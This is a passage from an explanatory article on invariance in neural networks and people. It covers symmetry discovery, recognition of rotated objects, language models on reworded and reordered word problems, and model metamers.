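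Tomàs and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the training set. Without the doubles, every remaining sum has its swapped partner in the set, and the system learns only the swap. Swapping 7 + 7 gives 7 + 7, so the swap cannot connect it to a training example. Removing 3 + 5 while keeping 5 + 3 breaks this symmetry, and the system then learns the rest of the group. The researchers tested the explanation on a 29-hour clock by starting the system with a kernel that already encoded just the swap. It got an unseen sum right exactly when the swapped sum was in the training set.

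Withholding any single sum also caused a failure, because each sum has one reflection in the group that leaves it in place. A system can therefore fail on one missing case yet learn the symmetry from a different, even smaller, set of examples. This makes it risky to infer from failure on one missing pose that a system can never learn rotation. But the result is empirical and concerns kernels, not neural networks. The task is also unusually favourable, because the group connects all the sums on the clock that have the same answer, whereas no rotation turns one person's handwritten 4 into another's.

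### Searching for the symmetry

Other researchers give a system an explicit way to represent the transformations it is looking for. Many use generators, which describe the first tiny step of a continuous transformation. Repeating the step produces the rest. On a flat sheet, the generator of rotations moves the point (x, y) a little in the direction (−y, x). To find the symmetry, a program only has to find the few numbers that define this direction.

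*Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025) describes three such methods. Augerino (2020) adjusts a range of transformations while training a predictor on transformed data, which makes the predictor approximately invariant or equivariant. LieGAN (2023) transforms the data and trains a second network to distinguish the result from the original data. If the second network cannot do so, the transformation is a candidate symmetry. LieGG (2022) extracts generators from a trained network, so it can diagnose what the network has learned, but it doesn't build a new network that uses the symmetry.

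A program can recover a symmetry that matters in physics from data. LieGAN has detected transformations from the Lorentz group of special relativity, according to *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025). But a symmetry of the data need not be a symmetry of the task, and *LieAugmenter* (2025) notes that many discovery methods look only for transformations that preserve the distribution of the data. If a collection has equal numbers of 6s and 9s, giving every picture a half turn leaves the collection looking much the same but makes every label wrong. Conversely, turning a collection of upright chairs upside down changes the collection but none of the labels, so such a method would miss the symmetry that would help a network recognize an upside-down chair.

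A search for symmetries can also find only the kinds its designers allow. Most methods for continuous symmetries consider only affine transformations. Some build more complicated generators from a list of functions, but *LieDiscover* (2026) notes that a predefined list limits them to combinations of its entries, and proposes constructing the list adaptively. Another difficulty is connecting the discovery of a symmetry to its use in prediction. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) criticizes LieGAN and LieGG for separating the two, and Augerino for learning an invariance that is hard to interpret. Its own method combines discovery and prediction in one training process.

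A system that has a model of a transformation can apply it to classes with few examples. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that produces new images, to imitate the changes that don't alter an image's class. When they used it, invariances transferred better to small classes, and performance rose on several unbalanced image datasets.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, had a network learn a transformation of its own internal code. They placed digits on random checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36°. The training images showed every digit at only five of the ten angles, from −72° to 72°. The network's code for each image was a list of 70 numbers. A table of numbers, called the operator, represented one step of rotation, so applying its inverse twice should undo a turn of 72°. They trained the network to produce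 the same list from two views of a digit after the operator had undone their rotations, and to classify the digit from that list.

To classify a test picture at an unknown angle, the program tried undoing each possible number of rotation steps on the picture's code. It kept the result closest to the stored codes of other digits already turned back to a standard pose, and classified that. An ordinary network with the same encoder and classifier lost accuracy sharply outside the training range, but with the operator, accuracy stayed nearly constant across all ten angles. A similar system trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately could handle most combinations of the two.

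The earlier networks lacked this kind of extension, which Dinh and Deny compare to mental rotation in people. But the researchers supplied much of the structure. They gave the network the number of steps between training views and required every rotation to be a repetition of a single step, which lets the operator extend to angles it has not seen. They also trained the operator to return to its starting point after 70 repetitions. A 36° step meets this condition because ten steps make a full turn and 70 is a multiple of 10. The network therefore had to learn how one step changes its code, but not that the steps form a group.

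The experiments also used a single layer to produce the code, which is enough for shifts and rotations in the image plane. Dinh and Deny do not know how many layers a solid object rotating in depth would require. Nobody has yet shown that such operators work outside the training range on large, complex datasets.

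## Networks and people on moved, resized and rotated objects

Perin and Deny could choose which poses their small networks saw in training. Nobody has that control over networks trained on millions of photographs, but researchers can draw an object at a chosen size, place and angle and show the same picture to a network and to people. Comparing their scores tests whether the same transformations leave the answers of both unchanged, and comparing their errors tests whether they confuse the same pictures.

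### From matching scores to matching errors

In 2016 Saeed Reza Kheradpisheh and colleagues made computer-generated pictures of aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships at seven levels of variation. At level 1 every object had a standard size, position and angle, and at level 7 all of these varied widely. People saw each picture for 25 milliseconds and then, after a short gap, a noise pattern that probably interrupted further processing. Against photographic backgrounds at level 7, a 19-layer network scored higher than people, while a simple classifier that worked directly on the pixels did no better than guessing. At level 1 the pixel classifier beat most of the deep networks, so high accuracy on objects in standard poses is not evidence of invariance.

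The comparison favoured the networks. People saw each picture only briefly, and the researchers trained a new final classifier for each network on 300 pictures per category at the same level of variation as the test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a network transfers to objects it has never seen transformed. The researchers also compared errors, and the best of the eight-layer networks confused categories in nearly the same pattern as people did.

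Two viewers can score the same on an object but fail on different pictures of it. For example, each might recognise seven of ten pictures of a bear but miss a different three. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, using 24 objects turned to any angle, moved up to 3° from the centre of view and varied in size. In more than 900,000 trials, 1,472 people saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose between two objects. Networks trained on labelled photographs accurately predicted which objects people confused, but none could account for which individual pictures of an object people found hard. By this stricter test, the networks and people did not have the same equivalence classes.

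Other researchers looked for poses that networks get wrong. Michael Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that well-known classifiers misclassified 97% of the possible poses of objects they recognised in ordinary poses. In 2023 Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny compared 37 newer networks. The best publicly available one, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses. The two studies used different objects and pictures, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress. As Ollikka and colleagues report, Abbas and Deny also found that networks trained on rotated pictures did well on objects turned in the plane of the picture but not on objects turned in depth, and that networks did worst when an object was 90° from its usual pose. Neither team tested people, so their results don't show whether people would do better.

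### Fifty-one objects in unusual poses

Ollikka and colleagues made that comparison using three-dimensional models of 51 everyday objects with a clear upright pose, such as a violin, a lawnmower and a cot. They rendered each object without a background in 180 random orientations and had EfficientNet label all the pictures. For each object, they kept the upright view, an unusual view that EfficientNet labelled correctly and, where there was one, an unusual view that it labelled incorrectly, for a total of 147 pictures.

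People and networks had to choose between two names for the object in each picture. The wrong name was usually EfficientNet's mistaken answer or, if EfficientNet had been right, its second-ranked answer. Five other vision networks were tested by comparing their scores for the two names. Seven vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, were also tested, and six of them were given the picture with a written question containing the two names. Of the 24 human participants, half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise. Afterwards, all the participants saw their pictures again without a time limit.

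| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Turning an object often changed the vision networks' answers, but it did not change people's answers when they had enough time. The networks were slightly more accurate than people on upright objects, but turning the objects removed most of their advantage over guessing, which would score 50%.

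When the researchers turned the objects by only 10° from their usual pose, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the drop probably doesn't come from the networks being unused to computer-drawn objects on blank backgrounds. The choice of pictures is a bigger concern, because nearly half of the rotated views had already fooled a network. This selection exaggerates the gap between networks and people but does not fully explain it. The five networks averaged 54.2% on the views that had fooled a network and 80.0% on the views that EfficientNet had recognised, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

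An earlier comparison by Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were catching up with people on distorted pictures. Ollikka and colleagues point out that most of those distortions, such as blur and changed colours, affect local texture but not the object's overall layout. Geirhos's participants also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which may have lowered the human scores that the networks had to match.

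### The same score at 40 milliseconds

After 40 milliseconds, people scored 69.8% on rotated objects, and the networks scored 67.1%. Several neuroscientists have proposed that networks of this kind are good models of the first sweep of activity through the visual system, before later areas send signals back. The errors do not support this proposal, although the similar scores seem to.

The other five networks also tended to misclassify the views that EfficientNet had misclassified, and their accuracy was 26 points lower on those views than on the other set. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, even when they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds.

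The researchers also compared viewers in pairs, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two viewers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong about it. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures. If they agreed on 79% instead, their consistency, κ, would be (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.5. Pairs of networks had significantly higher consistency than pairs of a network and a person. Random mistakes may explain part of this difference, since people's errors were less predictable than the networks' and only about four people saw each rotated picture, each for 40 milliseconds.

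Some of the individual mistakes suggest a reason. Most people recognised a rotated stretcher, but all the networks mistook it for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline and colour are much like a lampshade's, but the networks recognised it, possibly from the pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They acknowledge that testing this would require changing an object's surface without changing its shape.

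People also improved with more viewing time. Their accuracy on rotated objects rose by 19 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds, and was nearly perfect when they could look for as long as they liked, on average two seconds. They may have been collecting more evidence from a noisy signal, or using feedback between visual areas, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. Exchanges with other parts of the brain probably start too late to explain the early improvement. Mental rotation at the speed Shepard and Metzler measured is probably too slow to explain it, unless people kept turning the object in memory after the picture had gone.

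A vision network of the kind tested here runs the same fixed number of steps on every picture, however hard the picture is. Even if such a network matched the 98.9% that people reached without a time limit, it would have the invariance without the extra processing that people needed for it.

### Naming an object and saying which way it is turned

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of people with unlimited time, so at least one network-based system could already recognize objects despite these rotations in 2024. The reason is unclear. Seeing the two names together with the picture may have let it reconsider, as a person can. Its training data may also have contained more objects in unusual poses, or even the test objects, since Ollikka and colleagues had taken the three-dimensional models from a public website. Rephrasing the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95%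 to 91% on the views that EfficientNet had misclassified, so the score also depended somewhat on wording.

GPT-4o was given both this test and RotBench, in which a model has to report how far a photograph has been turned. It chose the right name for 84.8% of the rotated objects, but its accuracy in reporting orientation varied widely with the angle. On the larger set of 300 photographs, Niu and colleagues found that it was right for 99% of upright pictures, 93% of upside-down ones, 69% of those turned by 90° anticlockwise and 19% of those turned by 270°. The last two figures average 44%, which is lower than the 50% that a program would average if it detected only that a picture was sideways and always answered "90°".

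GPT-4o was thus fairly good at giving the name, which is the invariant response, but poor at giving the angle, which is part of the equivariant response. The comparison is loose because one test used single objects rotated in depth and the other used whole photographs rotated in the plane.

Further training on rotated pictures did not fix the weakness. A model that Niu and colleagues trained this way got much better at recognising upside-down photographs, but its accuracy at 90° rose when its accuracy at 270° fell, and vice versa. Some models that reason before answering did better when they were shown the photograph together with three further rotated copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 15 percentage points on sideways pictures. One of the four pictures was always upright, and models recognise upright pictures well.

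Judging a change of viewpoint is also hard for these models. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell how a camera had moved between two photographs of the same place. People scored around 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and did better when the viewpoint changed more. Many of the models did worse than random guessing. Older programs that match small details between photographs beat even the strongest openly available models. Unlike people, though, these programs became less accurate as the change in viewpoint grew.

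Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently. By early 2026, a different way of training had produced a much more human-like result. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, studied a network called VGGT. During training, it receives several photographs of one scene taken from different places and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible point is. Its designers built in no rules of geometry and no special treatment of objects.

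The task was to pick the odd one out of three pictures, without naming anything. Two pictures showed the same object from different sides, and the third showed another object. Some objects were chairs and tables, while others were abstract shapes generated by a program. VGGT had no training on the task, but it produces a confidence score for its estimates of distance, and this score tends to be higher when two pictures show the same thing. The researchers ran VGGT on every pair of pictures and took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as its answer.

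On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, a network trained on single photographs, scored 28.5%. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the improvement must come from what VGGT adds, except for any part that comes from how the researchers extracted the answers. For DINOv2, they simply compared the activations for whole pictures.

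People and VGGT both succeeded with unfamiliar abstract shapes, which is much more favourable evidence about transfer than the results with missing digits. The researchers also compared difficulty by sorting the trials into 30 groups according to VGGT's confidence. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. The correlation across groups was 0.83, though averaging over many trials makes a correlation look stronger than it would be for single trials. The layer at which VGGT's answer settled also predicted how long people took to respond, a first hint of similarity in processing as well as in answers. But the task lets people and VGGT compare two views directly, whereas recognising a lone upside-down chair requires comparing it with something remembered.

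### Perceptual effects without training for them

A more indirect way to compare networks with people is to check networks for well-known quirks of human vision that nobody trained them to have. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned 13 findings from psychology and neuroscience into statements that they could check from a network's activations. Many of these statements are predictions that the activations for one pair of pictures will be further apart than those for another pair.

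Take the Thatcher effect, Thompson's finding that a face with inverted eyes and mouth looks almost normal upside down. If d_up is the distance between the normal and the altered face when both are upright, and d_inv is the distance when both are inverted, the index

(d_up − d_inv) / (d_up + d_inv)

should be positive. Distances of 6 and 4 would give 0.2. A system that compared pictures pixel by pixel would get exactly zero, because turning two pictures over does not change how much their pixels differ.

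The researchers measured such effects in VGG-16, a common convolutional network, before and after it learned to classify photographs, and in four other trained networks. They counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last layer. The table lists six of the 13 effects.

| Effect | Untrained VGG-16 | Five trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right mirror images are more alike than up–down ones | No | All |
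| Differences in length count in proportion to length | No | All |
| Thatcher effect | No | Only one |
| Overall shape stands out more than small details | Yes | None |
| Differences in solid shape stand out more than differences in flat features | No | None |
| A partly hidden object resembles the same object in full view | No | None |

The second row is a version of Weber's law. Lines of 10 and 11 centimetres look about as different as lines of 20 and 22, because both pairs differ by 10%. Early layers of the trained VGG-16 responded to absolute differences in length, and later layers to relative ones. Jacob and colleagues suggest that recognising objects at different sizes may require the network to measure each feature against its surroundings. If so, networks and people might both follow Weber's law because both have to recognise objects despite changes in size, though the experiment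 did not test that explanation.

VGG-16's mirror confusion may have a simpler cause. Its designers included left–right mirrored copies of photographs in its training, which would lead the network to represent the two versions similarly whatever the photographs showed. Infants confuse mirror images without such training, so the shared effect is weak evidence that the confusion has the same origin in both.

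The Thatcher effect depended on what the network was trained on. In VGG-16, it appeared in some middle layers and slightly reversed in the last two. In a network of the same design trained to recognise people's faces, it grew from layer to layer and was strong by the final layers. Training on mostly upright faces is therefore enough to produce the effect in a network, which makes it more plausible that seeing mostly upright faces produces it in people.

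In the fourth row, by contrast, training made the network less like people. People see the overall shape of a large letter made of small letters before they see the small ones. The untrained network also favored the overall shape, but learning to classify photographs reversed this preference. Jacob and colleagues speculate that the photograph collection is responsible, since about 90 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which differ in fine detail. A preference for details would also fit the networks' mistake about the stretcher.

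A network can also show an effect for uninteresting reasons. When several objects are in view, many cells in the object-recognition area of a monkey's brain respond with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. The untrained VGG-16 followed this rule perfectly, but only because it gave almost the same response to every picture, so the researchers did not count the result.

All these results are about internal representation, the fourth sense of sameness. But they compare only the order of distances, and many different mechanisms could produce the same order.

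### Whether good predictions are evidence of similarity

Vision scientists are in dispute over the objection that systems can produce the same outcomes through different mechanisms. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, accepted in 2022, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues criticised ranking networks by how well they predict human choices or brain activity over a large, mixed set of pictures. They note that a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two work in entirely different ways. They want researchers to run controlled experiments that test a specific hypothesis by changing one property of the pictures at a time.

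They mainly criticize Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the primate visual system. One of its datasets contains recordings from cells in two monkeys that viewed objects at many sizes, positions and angles. This variation is what a test of invariance needs, but Brain-Score averages over it. Suppose one network predicts the cells' responses with a score of 0.9 for upright objects and 0.5 for turned ones, while another scores 0.7 for both. They would get the same overall score, even though only the first predicts worse when objects are turned.

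Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one of them, Marin Dujmović, and other researchers trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels. The small patch's position indicated the object's category, and the network learned to use it instead of the object. To compare the network with a monkey's brain, the researchers measured how differently each system responded to the two pictures in every possible pair, then correlated the two sets of measurements. With the patches in suitable positions, the correlation was about as high as for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had used the monkey data to choose those positions, so the experiment proves that a high correlation can be misleading, but not that existing high correlations are.

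The article also claims that networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". That is too strong if one accepts Jacob and colleagues' tests, in which the trained VGG-16 showed six of the 13 effects. But three of those six concern the responses of single cells in monkeys, not human perception. Several of the effects the network lacked involve solid shape and the relation of parts to wholes, which matter for recognising objects from new angles.

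The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. Researchers who maintain Brain-Score replied that the critics had offered no better model and that testing one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They also said that they were adding new comparisons between networks and people to their public set. They have a point about fragmentation, since a model built to explain one experiment may fail on the next. Adding controlled experiments to the ranking would meet part of the criticism if the ranking showed each result separately.

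Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) rejected both the hype about networks and the article's pessimism. They argued that a good model should explain, predict and work on actual images, and that networks were improving so fast that their current failures were a poor guide to future ones. Gemini's score on rotated objects and VGGT's on unfamiliar shapes support the last point. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that networks offer psychology a general framework for studying individual effects and the wider organisation of the mind together. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepted more of the criticism. It argued that the mismatch with human strategies was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate, but that better data and learning methods could correct it.

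In their response, Bowers and his co-authors wrote that nearly everyone, including themselves, expected networks to be important for modelling human vision. They still disagreed with their critics about what models are for and how to judge whether a network corresponds to a person. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) treats the dispute as a general one about evidence. A successful prediction supports a claim only if the prediction would probably have failed if the claim were false.

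By that standard, the agreement between VGGT and people about which trials are hard is promising but not yet a severe test. A trial could be hard for both simply because its two objects look alike. A more demanding experiment would use the same objects throughout, vary only the angle between the two views, and check whether VGGT's accuracy falls at the same angles as people's.

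## Language models on renamed, reordered and reworded problems

Word problems can test invariance in language models, the networks that learn to continue a text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are a cleaner test than photographs because logic and arithmetic determine which changes leave the answer the same, whereas people have to decide which changes to a photograph preserve its category.

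The table makes four changes to one short problem.

| Change | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mia has 3 full boxes of pens. A full box holds 4 pens. Mia needs 5 pens for school. How many pens can she spare? | 7 |
| Renaming | Omar has 3 full boxes of pens. A full box holds 4 pens. Omar needs 5 pens for school. How many pens can he spare? | 7 |
| Reordering | Mia needs 5 pens for school. A full box holds 4 pens. Mia has 3 full boxes of pens. How many pens can she spare? | 7 |
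| Rewording | Pens come in boxes of 4. If Mia takes 3 boxes and keeps 5 pens for school, how many pens are left over? | 7 |
| New numbers | Mia has 6 full boxes of pens. A full box holds 4 pens. Mia needs 10 pens for school. How many pens can she spare? | 14 |

The answer is the number of boxes times the pens per box, minus the pens needed. Names, order and wording don't appear in this formula, so a correct solver's answer is invariant to them. The last change doubles both the boxes and the pens needed, which doubles the answer, so it requires equivariance. A program that had memorised "7" would pass the first three tests and fail only this one.

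Renamings of the people in a problem form a group as long as no two people end up with the same name. Reorderings of its sentences also form a group, if no sentence depends on an earlier one. Rewordings do not, because small changes of wording can add up to a different meaning, so someone has to judge whether each paraphrase still asks the same question.

### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested a deeper kind of equivariance by changing a convention in each of 11 tasks while keeping the method of solution the same. For example, someone who understands carrying can add 25 and 17 in ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is 42, and in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten and the answer is 43.

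When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the drop. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programming language Python was changed to count list positions from 1 instead of 0. Asked whether a chess opening was legal, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 87.8% of the time with the usual starting position and 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

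GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests its skill depended on how often a convention appeared in its training text. But its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% after 16 worked examples, so it was not only recalling sums. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and acknowledged that nobody can make the two versions of a task exactly equal in difficulty.

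### Changing the order

Reordering should be easier to handle because the correct answer stays the same. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models some facts about a person and a list of rules in invented words, of the form "if blick, then dorp". The models had to write a complete proof that the person had some further property, and the researchers varied the order of the rules. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs when the list had 12 rules and the proof needed all of them.

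| Model | Rules in the order of the proof | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't yet apply, they often made up the fact it needed. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect larger.

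The researchers also reordered 220 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the researchers rewrote some of the problems in orders that a program had picked for making a model fail.

Some of the reordered problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of his remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The reader learns only afterward that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240, but a model that subtracted the lost bills at the end got 290. A hurried person could easily make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people also preferred some orders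 of premises to others. They state that order has no drastic effect on people's accuracy in simple deductions, but they didn't test people on their own problems.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. In a separate test, they added a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the 25 models they tested.

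| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When only the names changed, accuracy stayed close to its level on the original problems. It fell more when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

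The claim about new names and numbers has held up badly. In the ICLR blogpost *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors pointed out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each question, its score will fall outside the range from 74% to 90% on about one set in twenty. When they tested the models individually, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. When they tested groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

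The new problems also contained larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that, on this template, the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-mini by 4.5 percentage points. The model's accuracy actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates.

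Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion weights. They did not treat the 50 versions of each problem as independent questions. Performance changed significantly in only eight models, even without correcting for testing 20 models at once. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. In five, it disappeared whenever they changed the format of the worked examples before each question. They could attribute the drop purely to learned patterns in only two models.

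Mirzadeh and colleagues later conceded that their results are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. In their view, an ideal reasoner that solves a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so its results should not vary by chance. This reply has some force as a point about invariance. For most models, the researchers had turned off random word choice, so the same text should always have produced the same answer. If renaming Mia changed the answer, the new name was the cause. As with photographs, average scores can stay the same despite such failures, because a model may get different problems wrong before and after renaming. The critics showed that there is little evidence of a general decline in accuracy, but there could still be many individual failures of invariance.

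However, the ICLR Blogposts analysis found that the drop after adding an irrelevant sentence was significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

### Wording and irrelevant facts also affect people

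Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that people's answers to such simple problems hardly vary, but gave no data. Research on children suggests otherwise, at least for beginners. In 1983 Tom Hudson showed young children pictures of birds and worms and asked two questions that had the same answer. Among first-graders, 64% answered correctly when asked how many more birds than worms there were, and all answered correctly when asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm.

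Children also use numbers that have nothing to do with the question. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers of animals. They may have assumed that a teacher wouldn't mention useless numbers, and a language model trained on school problems could acquire the same habit.

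Changes in an argument's content also affect adults' reasoning. Jonathan Evans and colleagues reported in 1983 that people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4's accuracy on logical arguments fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Both drops are failures of the same logical invariance, so GPT-4's drop alone doesn't show that it differs from people. The sizes of the drops aren't comparable because the arguments were different.

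In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models the same analogies between strings of letters, such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?", some of which used a shuffled alphabet. People's accuracy stayed high with the shuffled alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in the alphabet rather than with recognizing the analogy, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when allowed to write and run code. If they are right, the models' answers were less invariant than people's, but the difference is weak evidence about whether the models could find the common structure.

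### Newer models

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models now show little of this weakness on grade-school problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used, in several ways and to different degrees. Paraphrasing or reformatting the problems had little effect on the stronger models' answers. Adding irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

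The large drops in the irrelevant-sentence test may also have occurred partly because some of the added sentences were relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their sentences, so a replication in 2026 used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all the new sentences, accuracy fell about as much as in the original test. But many of them could reasonably have changed the answer. One mentioned that some of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be irrelevant. On problems with those 117 sentences, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

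GPT-4o had been in the original test, so progress since 2024 can't explain its recovery. Ambiguity is the more likely explanation, although a language model did the filtering and may have kept the sentences that language models most easily ignore. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every mistake from 2024. In one problem, Liam asks what he should pay now for school supplies, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, took 10% off today's prices.

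Having a program do the arithmetic does not guarantee invariance either. Długosz and colleagues found that asking models to write code removed the effect of large numbers. Yet in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that relied on code was the least robust of those tested when names and numbers changed. The two results are compatible if the remaining errors occur when the model turns the words into a calculation, because running the code does not correct a wrong formula.

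Harder problems still expose failures. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered mathematics competition problems by renaming variables, rephrasing the text, adding distractions or moving the same mathematics to a different setting, and it lists examples in which these changes lowered the accuracy of leading models. Because the examples were selected, they are evidence that such failures still happen, but not of how common they are. Researchers would have to give the original and altered problems to human competitors to find out whether people fail in the same way, since their accuracy might also fall when unfamiliar notation hides a familiar method.

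## Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Tests that change a name or turn an object upside down can reveal only oversensitivity. To find excessive invariance, researchers search for different inputs that produce the same response in a network, then check whether people also treat those inputs as the same.

Suppose a response is the sum of two numbers. It is 4 for both (3, 1) and (104, −100), so nothing computed from this response alone can distinguish the two pairs, though a person sees the difference at once. Someone who tested the response only by swapping the two numbers would find it invariant, as a sum should be, but would not discover that (104, −100) gives the same response as (3, 1).

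A colour picture for a typical image network consists of about 150,000 numbers, which each layer combines in complicated ways. Nobody can list all the pictures that produce the same response in a layer, but a program can search for examples.

### Making a metamer from noise

A model metamer is an input that a program has adjusted until it produces nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural picture or sound does. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for vision and hearing networks. For a picture, the steps are:

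1. Give the network a natural picture and record its activations, A, in the chosen layer.
2. Give it a picture of random noise and record the activations, A′, in the same layer.
3. Calculate the normalised difference, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖. The bars stand for the size of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Change every pixel of the noise slightly, in the direction that reduces this difference fastest. Leave the network's weights as they are.
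5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the altered picture. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps and halved the largest permitted step after every 3,000.

This is gradient descent, the method that usually adjusts a network's weights during training, applied to the picture instead.

In the adding example, the natural input is (3,1), with an activation of 4. If the noise is (10,−2), its activation is 8 and the normalised difference is |4 − 8| / 4, or 1. Lowering either number reduces the normalised difference equally fast, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount until it reaches (8,−4), whose sum is 4. Gradient descent has changed only the sum, which determines the activation, so the two numbers are still 12 apart, as they were in the noise, while those in (3,1) are 2 apart. If a picture's metamer still looks like noise, the layer has probably discarded much of what made the picture recognisable.

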